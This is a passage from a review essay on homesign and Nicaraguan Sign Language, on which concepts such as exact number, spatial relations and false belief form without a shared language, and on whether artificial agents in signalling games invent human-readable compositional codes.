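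Homesigners start with the gestures that hearing people make as they talk and build something more regular. Goico and Horton's review describes children who use the same gesture for the same thing on different occasions and who put their gestures in a consistent order. The gestures reuse a small set of handshapes and movements in different combinations. Homesign is therefore at least partly compositional, in that the meaning of the whole follows from the parts and their arrangement. It lacks other features of languages, such as a system for marking tense and a community that passes it on. There is also no evidence so far that homesigners invent a counting sequence or a way to talk about false beliefs.

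### Eight children in two countries

*Spontaneous sign systems created by deaf children in two cultures* (Goldin-Meadow and Mylander, 1998) compared four deaf children in the United States with four in Taiwan. The researchers filmed each child twice, at age three or four, playing at home with their mother and a standard set of toys. None of the children had been exposed to a sign language, and none could say more than an occasional word. Together the children and their mothers made 10,398 gestures.

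The researchers wanted to know whether the children treated the participants in an event consistently. Suppose one mouse eats some cheese and another mouse goes to its hole. In English, both mice come before the verb and the cheese comes after it. Some languages have an ergative pattern, which groups the mouse that goes to its hole with the cheese and marks the mouse that eats differently.

Each of these events has three things to gesture, for instance the mouse, the eating and the cheese. The researchers looked at sentences in which a child gestured only two of the three, and counted how often each was included. In both countries, the children gestured the cheese at a high rate. They gestured the mouse at a similar rate when it was going to its hole, but much less often when it was eating. This is the ergative pattern, which neither English nor Mandarin follows, so the children are unlikely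 to have got it from the speech around them.

Most of the children also put the thing that moves before the movement, and the thing acted on before the action. A Taiwanese child called Qing gestured the thing acted on first in 29 out of 29 sentences. An American child called David was one of the exceptions, and did so in only 17 out of 35. Only Qing and David gestured the one acting on something, such as a mouse that is eating, often enough for anyone to check its position. Qing put it before the action, while David put it after.

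When one of these children gestured "boy" and then "hit", the boy was more likely to be the one who got hit, though an English speaker would probably think he had hit someone. Linguists could recognise the pattern because they knew it from other languages, so it belongs to the already-human grade, but a reader who knew only English would have to learn it.

The children also combined several ideas in one sentence. One boy gestured clapping, pointed at himself, gestured twisting and blowing, and pointed at his mother. He wanted her to twist open a jar and blow a bubble so that he could clap it. Sentences like this made up 32% to 54% of each child's total.

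The American children probably didn't learn all this from their mothers' gestures. Each mother made only two to five sentences in which the researchers could check the order, and more recordings revealed no consistent order either. As a group, the mothers gestured the cheese more often than the mouse eating it, as their children did. But they had no consistent way of treating the mouse that goes to its hole, and the treatment of that mouse is what makes a pattern ergative. In 15 of 20 earlier sessions, the child was also ahead of the mother, producing a larger share of complex sentences.

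The Taiwanese families are harder to interpret because most of those mothers ordered their gestures in the same way as their children. Goldin-Meadow and Mylander think the mothers more likely copied the children, since the American children arrived at the same patterns without a model to copy. This inference is reasonable, but it relies on four American children, and the Taiwanese recordings can't show who copied whom.

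### Slicing, digging and drawing

Rissman, Horton and Goldin-Meadow (2023), in *Universal Constraints on Linguistic Event Categories*, tested a finer distinction than the basic one of who did what to whom, namely how much a description of an action emphasizes the tool. The verb "slice" implies a blade, while "make" implies no tool in particular. Homesigners have a similar choice. To describe painting, a child can shape a hand as if it were holding a brush or like the brush itself.

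Ten homesigning children aged 3 to 11 leafed through *Richard Scarry's Best Word Book Ever*, which is full of animals doing everyday jobs, and described whichever pictures they liked. Six were from Guatemala and the others from Nicaragua, Taiwan, Turkey and the United States. 43 adults described the same pictures in English, Spanish or Mandarin, and speakers of each language judged whether the verbs highlighted a tool. Each picture got a score from 0 to 1 in each language, based on how often people used each verb and how strongly that verb highlighted a tool. The picture of a rabbit slicing oranges scored 0.70 in English and Spanish and 0.80 in Mandarin.

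The children were more likely to shape a hand like the tool when a picture had a high score in the spoken languages. The correlation was 0.42, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. This was much weaker than the agreement between adults speaking different languages, where correlations ranged from 0.65 to 0.80. Neither the size of the tool in the picture nor how well a hand can imitate its shape explained the result. When the children described tools shown on their own, the relationship was weak and could have been chance, so the relationship seems to depend on what the tool is doing.

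Rissman and colleagues suggest that a tool stands out when it leaves its own shape in the thing it is used on, as a knife does in meat or a shovel does in soil. They came up with this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs a fresh test. Writing and drawing are exceptions to the general agreement, because their verbs scored high in the spoken languages but the children never shaped a hand like a pencil. The natural handshape for a pencil is an extended index finger, which homesigners already use for pointing and for tracing shapes in the air. If that is the reason, the mismatch comes from the limits of hands and is weak evidence of how the children think of drawing.

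Established sign languages also use the choice between the two handshapes. In many of them, a hand that holds the object implies that somebody is acting on it, and a hand shaped like the object implies that nobody is. *From iconic handshapes to grammatical contrasts* reports that the handshapes of individual homesigners, including a child called Julio, partly match this convention.

### A new language in Managua

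Homesigners are usually the only people who use their system as a main language. *Children creating core properties of language* (Senghas, Kita and Özyürek, 2004) reports that deaf people in Nicaragua had little contact with each other before the late 1970s, and no sign language had developed. Children in this position met one another when an expanded primary school for special education opened in the capital, Managua, in 1977. A vocational school followed in 1981. About 50 deaf pupils enrolled at first, and by 1981 there were more than 200.

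The teachers taught in Spanish, with little success. But the pupils gestured to one another in and out of school, and their gestures grew into Nicaraguan Sign Language. Each year's new pupils learned it from the older ones and changed it in the process. By 2004 it had about 800 signers, and the youngest were the most fluent. Older signers still signed much as they had when the language was new, so researchers could study its earlier stages by filming people of different ages.

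Senghas and colleagues filmed ten signers from each of three cohorts, defined by the year a signer was first exposed to the language. All thirty had started learning it by the age of six. Each watched a cartoon and told the story to another signer. Ten hearing Nicaraguans told it in Spanish, and the researchers analysed only the gestures they made as they spoke.

The cartoon contained movements with both a manner, such as rolling, and a path, such as going down. The two happen at the same time, and a hand can show them together by turning as it descends. A signer can also make one sign for rolling and another for descending, much as English uses separate words in "roll down". The table shows how often each group used these two methods when expressing both manner and path.

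| Group | Both in one movement | Separate, in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing Spanish speakers' gestures | 100% | 0% |
| First cohort (before 1984) | 73% | 27% |
| Second cohort (1984 to 1993) | 32% | 78% |
| Third cohort (after 1993) | 38% | 73% |

Some rows add up to more than 100% because signers sometimes used both methods in the same expression.

Using separate signs can be ambiguous, because "roll" followed by "descend" could mean that something rolled and then went down. Some signers avoided this by repeating the first sign, as in "roll descend roll", which shows that the descent happened during the rolling. Signers from all three cohorts used patterns like this, but the hearing speakers never did.

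The first cohort had reached adolescence by the time separate signs became common, and most of its members never fully adopted them. Senghas and colleagues conclude that children are inclined to break wholes into parts and put the parts in sequence, and that this becomes harder after childhood. An earlier study by Senghas and Marie Coppola, reported in Bower's *Deaf kids establish own sign language*, similarly concluded that successive groups of children aged 10 and under can create a language together as well as learn one.

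The linguist Getz, in *The Developmental Trajectory of Combinatorial Patterning in Nicaraguan Sign Language* (2015), accepts the figures but doubts that children have a lasting preference for sequences. Established sign languages, such as American Sign Language (ASL), commonly express manner and path in a single movement. Unlike an ordinary gesture, this movement is built from standard parts according to rules. Separate signs in Nicaragua might therefore be a passing stage toward such combinations. If so, single movements should become more common again as the language matures. They rose from 32% to 38% between the second and third cohorts, but with ten signers in each group, a change that small could easily be due to chance.

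Getz also cites later work suggesting that the splitting began before there was a community. In *On the way to language*, a study of Turkish children by Özyürek, Furman and Goldin-Meadow (2015), homesigners often showed manner and path together and then added a gesture for just one of them. Their hearing mothers did this far less. Researchers who went back to the Nicaraguan recordings found that most of the first cohort's single movements were followed by an extra sign of the same kind. It looks as though individual children start to separate manner and path on their own, and a community of children then makes the separation routine. English speakers already have both concepts, and in this respect they would find the newer signing easier to follow than the older.

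### Who can read a homesigner?

Linguists find these patterns by replaying recordings many times, but a homesigner's family has to understand the gestures as they happen. In *Successful communication does not drive language development*, Carrigan and Coppola (2017) tested how well families do this. Their four studies involved four deaf Nicaraguan adults who had used homesign all their lives and didn't know one another.

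The homesigners had watched short videos of simple events, such as a man kissing a woman or a sheet of paper burning, and described each one on camera. In the first study, each mother watched her own child's descriptions as often as she liked and chose the matching picture from four. The mothers had lived with their homesigning children for more than twenty years. They scored 46%, 48%, 53% and 75%, where guessing would give 25%. All four did better when a hearing son or daughter described the same events in Spanish, though for one mother the difference was not quite statistically significant. When the man and woman in an event could swap roles, the mothers' most common mistake was to choose the picture that showed the roles reversed.

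In the second study, six siblings and one father took the same test. The four younger siblings, who had known the homesigner since birth, all scored 71% or 72%. Two older brothers scored 57% and 62%, and the father scored 56%. Across all the relatives, those who were younger when they first interacted with the homesigner understood more, but the number of years together made no detectable difference. The mother who scored 75% fits this pattern, since she was 16 when her son was born. The small sample of eleven people from four families makes it hard to separate the effect of starting young from the effect of being young now.

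The mothers might have done badly because the descriptions left things out. For the third study, an assistant who knew nothing about the grammar of sign languages checked every description. Between 67% and 83% of each homesigner's descriptions had a gesture for everything important in the event. Some were still too vague to pick out one picture, especially when the two people could swap roles. For those events, only about 50% to 81% of the descriptions were clear enough.

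In the fourth study, four deaf ASL signers who had never met the homesigners took the test. Their only introduction to each homesign system was a few practice items. Each scored higher than the mother of the homesigner they watched, and the difference was statistically significant in three of the four pairs. On the descriptions that were clear enough, the ASL signers chose the right picture 82 to 100% of the time, and the mothers 18 to 80%. None of the relatives did significantly better than the ASL signer who watched the same homesigner.

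Carrigan and Coppola argue that the need to be understood can't have given homesign its structure. If mothers had shaped the system by responding to some gestures and not others, they should understand it, but they had trouble. Carrigan and Coppola think the mothers knew most of the gestures but couldn't process them quickly enough, because they had started using them as adults and with only one person.

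The ASL signers' high scores are good evidence that a practised outsider can read a homesigner's vocabulary, but weaker evidence about the grammar. Carrigan and Coppola note that only 16 of the 77 test items required viewers to work out who was acting on whom. For the rest, viewers only had to recognise the gestures for the people, objects and actions, most of which looked like what they stood for. Another objection is that ASL signers may simply be good at guessing, because they spend their lives dealing with people who can't sign. Carrigan and Coppola reply that the test offered no context to guess from, and that decades with the homesigner should have given the family a bigger advantage.

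The mothers shared every concept in the test with their children, such as kissing and pushing a chair, but still often failed to understand the descriptions. Failing to understand someone's signals is therefore poor evidence that the concepts behind them are alien. Understanding also depends a lot on who is reading, since experience with signing in general helped more than long acquaintance with the person.

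### The child, the family and the community

Susan Goldin-Meadow calls the features that keep appearing in homesign "resilient", meaning that children are predisposed to develop them in widely different conditions. On this view, most of the structure comes from the child. The evidence is strongest where children in different countries gesture like one another but not like their parents, as with the ergative pattern.

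Carrigan and Coppola leave open whether the children have innate knowledge of grammar or just learn in ways that tend to produce this kind of structure. Either would be an inductive bias that children have because they are human. Carrigan and Coppola also think that a child needs people to communicate with, even if those people understand badly. They mention three deaf adolescents who didn't seem to have developed homesign systems like those in Nicaragua, perhaps because they had lacked regular social contact.

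Some more recent researchers object to the idea that an isolated child invents a language from nothing. Goico and Horton point out that the early studies concentrated on children under five, whose social lives are limited anyway. Researchers who have since spent long periods with deaf people in Peru, Guatemala, Nepal and elsewhere describe them building houses, playing games and moving between home and school. Their signs reflect local habits, such as killing a chicken by wringing its neck. In rural Mali, a deaf child can draw on hearing people's customary gestures, and some researchers think the signing that develops there differs in kind from the homesign of an American child whose parents were told to rely on speech. Four of the six Guatemalan children in the tool study also knew at least one other deaf signer.

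This criticism matters most for vocabulary. A sign based on wringing a chicken's neck depends on having seen people do it. The criticism is weaker against the ergative pattern, because the American mothers didn't use that pattern. But homesigners still get a lot of non-linguistic human data, and their concepts of tools, tasks and people could come from watching others.

Quam's study of nine adult homesigners in Nicaragua, a large group for this field, challenges the child-centred view more directly. Homesigners often leave out one of the participants in an event, which makes it hard to tell how they distinguish the one who acts from the one acted on. Quam designed a task in which they had to mention both to be understood. They usually did, but they had no systematic way, such as a fixed order or use of space, of showing which was which. This conflicts with the usual account of homesign, including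 earlier work by Coppola and Elissa Newport that found a consistent grammatical subject in the descriptions of three of the Nicaraguan homesigners. The children in the 1998 study mostly revealed their pattern by what they left out, so it may not carry over to sentences that mention every participant.

Quam also tracked the homesigners' eyes as they watched events without describing them, to see whether they would learn to anticipate a pattern that depended on who was acting on whom. They showed no sign of learning it, and Quam suggests that these concepts may need more language than researchers had expected. However, in an earlier study that used the same method, ordinary adults also failed to anticipate the pattern when they had to repeat speech aloud as they watched, even though they knew the difference between hitting and being hit. The task may therefore measure whether people can put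 the distinction into words as they watch, in which case homesigners could fail it and still have the concept.

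## Which concepts fail to form without a shared language?

Quam's eye-tracking result doesn't show whether the homesigners lacked a concept or just couldn't use it in time. Other researchers have tested single concepts with cards, boxes and hidden objects, so that people can show what they know with little or no language. Most of this work concerns exact number, the positions of objects and other people's false beliefs. The deaf people who took part had little or no access to a language as children, and nothing in these studies suggests they were less able to learn one.

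### Exact number

Speakers of Pirahã and Mundurukú, two languages of the Brazilian Amazon, have no words for exact large numbers and have trouble making two large sets equal unless they can pair the objects off. This may be because they lack the words, or because little in their lives calls for exact counting. Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues (2011), in *Number without a language model*, separated these explanations by testing four homesigners aged 20 to 29 in Nicaragua, where everyone around them counts. All four had jobs and did as well as hearing siblings and friends at rotating shapes in their heads. The researchers also tested four hearing Nicaraguans without schooling and two deaf ASL signers for comparison.

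All four homesigners could identify coins and notes and compare their values. Three scored above chance on every money task, which included judging whether nine 10-unit coins are worth more than a 100-unit note.

The homesigners had more difficulty when asked how many things were on a card. They were always right up to four. For cards with more than three items, they held up the right number of fingers only 44% of the time, even with no time limit, though they were usually close. The comparison groups did well because they could count. When the experimenter showed each card for only a second or two, so that everyone had to estimate, the homesigners were right on 31% of these larger sets and the hearing adults on 34%. The two groups estimate about equally well, and the hearing adults do better only when they have time to count.

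The homesigners knew that a large set has an exact size, but they had no reliable way to find out what it was. In one test, the experimenter put between 3 and 20 objects in a box and held up fingers for the number. She then stirred the objects, left them alone, took one out, put it back or doubled them. When the number hadn't changed, the homesigners repeated the original gesture 97% of the time. When it had changed, they never repeated it, and 92.5% of their new answers went in the right direction. They therefore knew that stirring objects doesn't change their number and that removing one does.

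The same difficulty appeared in tasks that needed no number gestures. When the homesigners had to make a set equal to the experimenter's, they succeeded 93% of the time for sets of up to three and 33% of the time for larger sets. The two comparison groups succeeded 91% and 94% of the time on the larger sets. The homesigners did best with poker chips that stayed in view, where they raised a finger for each chip. But they didn't line their chips up with the experimenter's, which would have guaranteed the right answer. In another task, the experimenter knocked on their fists and they had to knock back the same number of times, but they didn't use their fingers to keep track. Two of them tried a version with toe taps, which left their hands free, and did no better.

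Coppola, Spaepen and Goldin-Meadow (2013) connect this pattern to two number systems that people may share with other animals, one that tracks up to three items exactly and one that estimates larger quantities. Everything the homesigners did with number is therefore familiar to people who count, but the homesigners lacked counting itself, which most people learn as small children.

This is a problem for Minsky's argument that any mind searching through simple processes would soon find counting. These adults had ordinary brains, decades of experience and good reasons to count, but they still didn't develop a general way to do so. A defender of Minsky could answer that the adults hadn't found an alternative to counting either. But a procedure that is very simple to write down can still be hard for a particular kind of learner to discover.

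Spaepen and colleagues don't claim to know which part of language matters. It could be the memorised list of number words, the rules for combining them, or simply having stable symbols that reduce the load on memory. They also suggest that tally marks, written numerals or an abacus might serve as well. If so, people need some tool for counting, and language is the usual way they get one.

### Top, middle and bottom

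In *Spatial language facilitates spatial cognition* (Gentner, Özyürek and colleagues, 2013), five homesigning children in Istanbul, with an average age of 4 years 8 months, watched short videos and were asked what had happened. In one, a toolbox moved onto the roof of a school bus. The children expressed movement to or from something in 65% of their gesture sentences, about as often as hearing Turkish children did in speech (59%). But they expressed where one object ended up in relation to another, such as on top of it, in only 3% of their sentences (two sentences in total), compared with 28% for the hearing children.

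Gentner and colleagues then tested whether this affects how children reason about space when they don't have to describe anything. Thirteen homesigners and thirteen hearing children each saw two identical boxes with three levels. The experimenter put a "winner" card on one level of the first box, and the child had to find the winner on the same level of the second. The researchers chose the hearing children so that both groups scored nearly the same on a shape-fitting puzzle, which made the homesigners about eight months older on average.

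| Task | Homesigners | Hearing children |
|---|---|---|
| Find the card when all the cards look alike | 45% | 74% |
| Find the card when a matching pattern is on the wrong level | 42% | 54% |
| Remember where the card was in the first box | 64% | 87% |

Guessing would be right 33% of the time. Forgetting explains only part of the difference between the groups, because even when the children remembered the card's place in the first box, the homesigners found its partner less often (46% of the time, against 67% for the other group). The homesigners seemed to understand the game, since both groups did well on easy trials with the winning card beside the box.

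Hearing children provide some evidence that the words help. In earlier experiments by Loewenstein and Gentner, American preschoolers did better at this game if the experimenter said "I'm putting it at the top" instead of "I'm putting it here", and they still did better days later when nobody used the words. The Turkish result is less direct because only two of the thirteen homesigners had also taken part in the video study, so the researchers mostly inferred that these children had no gestures for top and bottom. Gentner and colleagues also concede that growing up without access to a language limits a child's learning in many other ways. Three of the homesigners scored above chance when the cards looked alike, so a few may have had a usable notion of "same level" without a word for it.

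A 2010 study by Pyers, Shusterman and others, as described by Gentner and colleagues, compared two groups of Nicaraguan signers with different amounts of spatial language. One group had learned Nicaraguan Sign Language when it was new, and the other had learned it about ten years later, when it had become richer. As adults, they had to find a location after being disoriented in one task, and after the whole layout had been rotated in another. The later learners did better on both. People who marked left and right more consistently in their signing did better at the disorientation task, while those who more often gave information about the landmark did better at the rotation task. A general difference between the groups, such as age, would not easily explain such specific links.

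Pyers told National Geographic in *New Nicaraguan sign language shows how language affects thought* that these skills depend on having a language, whichever one it is. A single case from 2011, which Gentner and colleagues also summarise, fits this view. A deaf 13-year-old boy who had grown up without a language could show with gestures how many objects were in a scene, but not that a cat was on top of a dog. He also failed a task in which he had to find his way after being disoriented.

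### What other people believe

Someone who understands false beliefs can predict that another person will act on something untrue. In *Language promotes false-belief understanding* (2009), Pyers and Senghas tested this ability in adult and adolescent users of Nicaraguan Sign Language, using a picture story described in Scientific American. Two boys put a toy under a bed. One leaves, and the other moves the toy. The participant then chooses between two final pictures, in which the first boy returns and looks either under the bed or in the new place.

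The adults who had learned the early form of the language as children used few signs for mental states, such as "know" and "think", and didn't show that they understood false beliefs. Pyers and Senghas followed the signers for two years, and those whose language developed in that time also got better at predicting false beliefs. They conclude that learning a language drives this understanding, beyond the effect of social experience.

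In a later study, *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, Gagne and Coppola (2017) tested understanding of beliefs separately from understanding of simpler facts about other people's minds. They compared four adult homesigners, six of the earliest Nicaraguan signers and eight hearing adults with little or no schooling. Everyone could identify which picture a person across the table was looking at. The homesigners also did as well as the others at working out how an object looked from the other side and at recalling a scene that no longer matched what was in front of them.

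The belief tasks were harder. In one, participants chose among plates with one, two and four biscuits, then discovered that the four biscuits were fake. In another, they matched a matchbox with a candle or cigarettes, then opened the matchbox and found a key. A newcomer then faced the same choices, and the participants earned a little money each time they correctly predicted what the newcomer would do.

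| Group | Passed biscuit task | Passed matchbox task |
|---|---|---|
| Homesigners | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Early Nicaraguan signers | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Hearing adults with little or no schooling | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The homesigners predicted that the newcomer would take the plate with two real biscuits and match the matchbox with a lock, as someone who knew the truth would. They weren't guessing, and had evidently remembered the trick.

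At least half of the hearing adults also failed each task, despite having had a full language from birth, which makes the homesigners' failure much harder to interpret. If homesigners had the same chance of passing as the hearing adults, all four would fail the biscuit task about 6% of the time and the matchbox task about 15% of the time. Schooling may therefore matter as well as language. Gagne and Coppola mention another possible explanation. Deaf people often find that hearing people know things they couldn't have seen, such as who is running down the hall, so a deaf participant could reasonably expect a hearing researcher to know about the key.

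Five of the six signers had taken the same kind of test ten years earlier, and they did no better this time. That supports the view that social experience alone isn't enough. But they had also been using a sign language for those ten years, so continued use of a language doesn't always bring the improvement Pyers and Senghas saw. Gagne and Coppola suggest that exposure to verbs such as "believe" is what matters. They note that the earlier gains were incomplete and didn't extend to every kind of false-belief task.

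Research on deaf children also links understanding false beliefs to language. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* reviews studies in which deaf children with delayed language took false-belief tests that needed almost no words. Their scores still correlated with their vocabulary and their grasp of sentences like "he thinks the toy is under the bed", so the difficulty probably isn't just in following instructions. In *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects*, the philosopher Begby (2023) disagrees with the usual interpretation and argues that false-belief tests may underestimate what deaf people with delayed language understand.

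### Genie and Ildefonso

The most famous case of a child without language is a girl researchers called Genie. Social workers in the Los Angeles area found her in 1970, when she was 13. Her father had kept her in a room since she was a toddler, tied to a chair much of the time, and had beaten her for making noise. The linguist Susan Curtiss, who worked with her for years, reported that Genie learned many words and began to combine them but acquired little English grammar. Genie did very well on some visual tests. Another linguist, Peter Jones, later argued from the records that she had learned more grammar than Curtiss concluded.

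Genie's case is often cited but is weak evidence of what a person is like without language, because she also had almost no play, conversation, affection or chance to explore, and she was malnourished and abused. Nobody knows whether she also had a disability from birth. Any of these could explain why she lacked a particular concept. The homesigners in Nicaragua and Istanbul lived with their families and took part in ordinary life, so studies of them provide much better evidence about the effects of language.

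In her memoir *A Man Without Words* (1991), the sign-language interpreter Susan Schaller describes meeting Ildefonso, a 27-year-old deaf man from Mexico who knew no sign language, in a class for deaf adults in Los Angeles. He copied her signs as if they were instructions. Schaller eventually stopped teaching him directly and instead taught the sign for "cat" to an imaginary pupil while he watched. He suddenly grasped that things have names, began demanding signs for everything around him, and wept.

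According to Steven Pinker's retelling in *The Language Instinct* (1994), Ildefonso learned to add on paper in three minutes. Once he could sign, he told Schaller that he had begged his parents to send him to school. He also introduced her to other deaf adults who knew no language. They handled money, played cards and told each other long stories in mime.

The memoir is good evidence that an adult can live and work without a conventional language, remember his childhood and learn what a name is at 27. It is much weaker evidence about which concepts he had before then. Schaller didn't run controlled tests, and the language he had just learned may have shaped what he later signed about his past. He also mimed with friends, so he may have had something like a homesign system. How quickly he learned to add fits Spaepen and colleagues' suggestion that marks on paper could replace number words,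 but it is only one anecdote.

### Learning a first language late

If a missing concept depends on language, it might appear once someone learns one. But a first language is harder to learn late. Mayberry, Lock and Kazmi showed this in 2002 with deaf adults who had all started learning ASL well after early childhood. Those who had been born hearing and had learned to speak before they became deaf ended up much better at ASL than those who had had little access to any language before it. Learning a spoken language early had helped them learn a signed one later.

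The effects on concepts are less consistent. Gagne and Coppola cite research on deaf Australians who began learning sign language late and whose understanding of other minds continued to improve in adulthood. They think this group had an advantage over the early Nicaraguan signers because Australian Sign Language was already well established and had many verbs for mental states. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills*, a review, describes a study of deaf young adults in which the age of learning to sign didn't predict performance on more advanced tests of understanding other minds. However, the tests were probably in writing, so they may have measured reading too.

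The delay may matter less for space once people have a language. *Late sign language exposure does not modulate the relation between spatial language* (Karadöller, Sümer and colleagues, 2022) compared how deaf children and adults describe where things are with how well they remember it. People who were exposed to sign language late showed the same link between the two as everyone else. This doesn't contradict the results from Istanbul, because the children there had no sign language at all.

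### Losing a language

People with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, seem at first to show that none of these concepts needs language. In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) review cases of people who can barely use words or grammar but can still do mathematics, reason about causes, find their way around and work out what someone else believes. Consistent with this, brain scans of healthy adults show that the areas that respond to language stay largely inactive while people do arithmetic, solve logic problems or think about other people's thoughts.

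But a person with aphasia usually had a language for decades before losing it. Someone who learned to count with words may later be able to calculate without them. The aphasia evidence shows that an adult can use a concept of exact number or false belief without language, but not that the adult could have formed it without language, which the studies of homesigners test.

Fedorenko and colleagues give two replies to this objection. Language and reasoning already use separate brain systems in young children, so early thinking probably doesn't run on language either. And deaf people who grew up with little or no access to language can still learn mathematics, compare relations and build chains of causes. The second reply is only about what people can learn. Spaepen's homesigners hadn't worked out a counting system for themselves, but nobody has shown that they couldn't learn one.

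On this account, lacking a language does harm mainly because people lose a source of information. A child who can't follow conversations misses thousands of remarks about who knows what, how many things there are and where they go. Gentner and colleagues think instead that words give people a new way to represent such facts. It is hard to tell from the homesigner studies which view is right, because a child who gains access to a language gains both the information and the words. Watumull, in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, rejects Fedorenko and colleagues' conclusion and holds that language creates thoughts. That argument rests on aesthetic philosophy and linguistic theory, and the patients who reason without language remain a problem for it.

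### Which concepts need a shared language?

In each area studied, homesigners have part of what speakers and signers have, so the studies don't neatly separate concepts that need language from concepts that don't.

| Area | Forms without a shared language | Seems to need one, or something that does its job |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Exact small numbers, estimates of larger ones, and the idea that a set has an exact size | A general method for finding the exact size of a large set |
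| Space | Movement to and from things | Reliable use of relations such as "top" and "middle" |
| Other minds | What another person sees, and how it looks from there | Predicting that someone will act on a false belief |

The evidence is strongest for number, because unschooled hearing adults could count and the homesigners could not. It is weaker for space, where the children were young and some succeeded without spatial words. It is weakest for false beliefs, because many hearing adults also failed the tests.

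The concepts homesigners form without a shared language are mostly close to perception and action. They can see three sheep, a box moving or the direction of someone's gaze, but counting is a procedure that somebody had to invent, and a false belief is invisible. Visibility isn't always enough, since a cat on top of a dog is as visible as a cat walking towards one. Gentner and colleagues suggest that fixed spatial relations are harder to pick out than they seem to adults who have had words for them since childhood.

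None of these studies found a concept in a homesigner that other people couldn't recognise. The tests were very unlikely to find one, because researchers chose every concept in advance from those they already had. The tests can show that a homesigner lacks a method of counting, but scoring answers as right or wrong would probably miss a way of thinking about quantity that no language has a word for.

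## Do artificial agents that invent a language invent a readable one?

Homesigning children have human brains and spend their days watching other people, so we would expect someone to be able to understand the signs they invent. Artificial agents have neither human brains nor that experience. Researchers can also record every message, compare it with what the sender saw, and repeat the experiment with new agents. In most experiments the agents soon solve their task, but people can read the resulting code only if the researchers set up the task to favour a readable one. Even then, the concepts behind the code often come from the researchers.

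### The signalling game

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis described a game to explain how signals can get meanings without anyone first agreeing on them in words. A sender sees something that a receiver can't. The sender picks a signal, the receiver acts on it, and both do well if the action suits what the sender saw. No signal means anything at first, but once some pairing of signals with situations happens to work, both players have a reason to stick to it.

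The guessing games that networks play are versions of Lewis's. The message is usually a short string of symbols, and in some games the receiver has to rebuild a description of the object instead of picking it out. Bailey, Child and Weyde (2026), in *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages*, survey about ten years of such experiments. They point out that training is difficult because networks normally learn through many small adjustments, but a symbol is either chosen or not. Most researchers therefore either reinforce whichever choices led to a reward or use a smooth approximation of the choice during training.

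Suppose the objects come in three colours and three shapes, and a message is two symbols long, each of them a, b or c. That makes nine objects and nine possible messages. Here are two codes the agents might arrive at:

| Object | Compositional code | Arbitrary code |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | aa | ab |
| Red square | ab | aa |
| Red triangle | ac | cb |
| Green circle | ba | bc |
| Green square | bb | ca |
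| Green triangle | bc | ba |
| Blue circle | ca | ac |
| Blue square | cb | bb |
| Blue triangle | cc | cc |

In the compositional code, the first symbol gives the colour and the second gives the shape. The arbitrary code has no such rule, but it still gives each object its own message, so agents using either code earn the full reward. There are 362,880 ways to pair nine objects with nine messages, and only 72 of them use one position for colour and the other for shape. Agents that picked one of these pairings at random would therefore get a compositional code about once in 5,040 attempts.

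The codes differ in how well they handle new objects. Suppose the agents never see a red circle, a green square or a blue triangle during training. With the compositional code, a receiver that gets the message "bb" can work out that it means a green square, because b in first place has always gone with green and b in second place with squares. With the arbitrary code, the message for a green square is "ca", and the receiver can only guess which of the three missing objects it means, because the other messages give no clue.

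Researchers also measure compositional structure directly, most often with topographic similarity. For every pair of objects, they count how many attributes differ and how many symbols differ between the two messages, then calculate the correlation between the two counts. The nine objects make 36 pairs, of which 18 differ in one attribute and 18 in both. In the compositional code, the two counts always agree, so the correlation is 1. In the arbitrary code, half of the pairs in each group have messages that differ in one symbol and half have messages that differ in two, so the correlation is 0.

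Real languages would not score perfectly on this measure either. In *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication*, Gilberti, Storks and Dai (2025) give the example of the Spanish verb ending "-amos", which expresses first person, plural and present tense at once. English "sang" marks the past by changing the vowel. They found that the invented codes were less compositional than Spanish and Arabic verb forms. But the agents tended to merge grammatical attributes with each other and keep them separate from the root, as human languages do.

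### Codes that worked but nobody could read

By 2017 several groups had reported that agents could, without human supervision, develop languages that people could interpret. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, tested how easily this happens. Their world had 64 objects, each with one of four colours, four styles and four shapes. One agent, A-Bot, saw an object. Another, Q-Bot, had to report two of the object's attributes, such as colour and shape, but A-Bot didn't know which two. They exchanged single symbols for two rounds, with Q-Bot going first. The researchers trained the agents on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest.

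| Q-Bot's symbols | A-Bot's symbols | A-Bot remembers the first round | Correct on training objects | Correct on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 100% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 100% | 74.4% |

When each agent had 64 symbols, A-Bot mostly ignored Q-Bot's questions and sent a pair of symbols that identified the whole object. Both "14, 31" and "40, 1" stood for a filled red triangle. When Q-Bot had 3 symbols and A-Bot had 12, there was exactly one symbol for each attribute and one for each value, but the agents didn't use them that way. The meaning of A-Bot's symbols depended on the round and the question. A readable code appeared only when A-Bot had four symbols and no memory of the first round. Q-Bot then used X to ask about colour, Y for shape and Z for style, and when A-Bot answered 1 to a question about colour, it always meant blue.

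Kottur and colleagues conclude that a compositional code is one of many good solutions, and that agents won't find it unless they need it. The nine-object example illustrates this. But A-Bot received each object as a list with separate entries for colour, style and shape, and the reward depended on naming those attributes. The researchers had already supplied these human concepts, so the experiment mainly tests how agents express them.

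Pictures don't come divided up in this way. *How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018) repeated an earlier experiment in which two agents saw the same two photographs, taken from 463 categories such as beaver and bayonet. The sender knew which photograph was the target and had to indicate it with one of 100 symbols. In a harder version, the agents saw different photographs of the same two categories, so a sender looking at one beaver had to direct the receiver to another. This should have encouraged the agents to use a symbol for beavers in general.

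Then the researchers replaced the photographs with random noise. Agents trained on the easier game still chose correctly 95% of the time, and agents trained on the harder one 87%, where guessing would give 50%. A symbol for beavers would not help agents tell two noise images apart. When the researchers switched which of the two images was the target, the sender's most likely symbol changed in more than 99% of cases. The symbols therefore seem to express a comparison between two images, such as which one has more of some low-level property.

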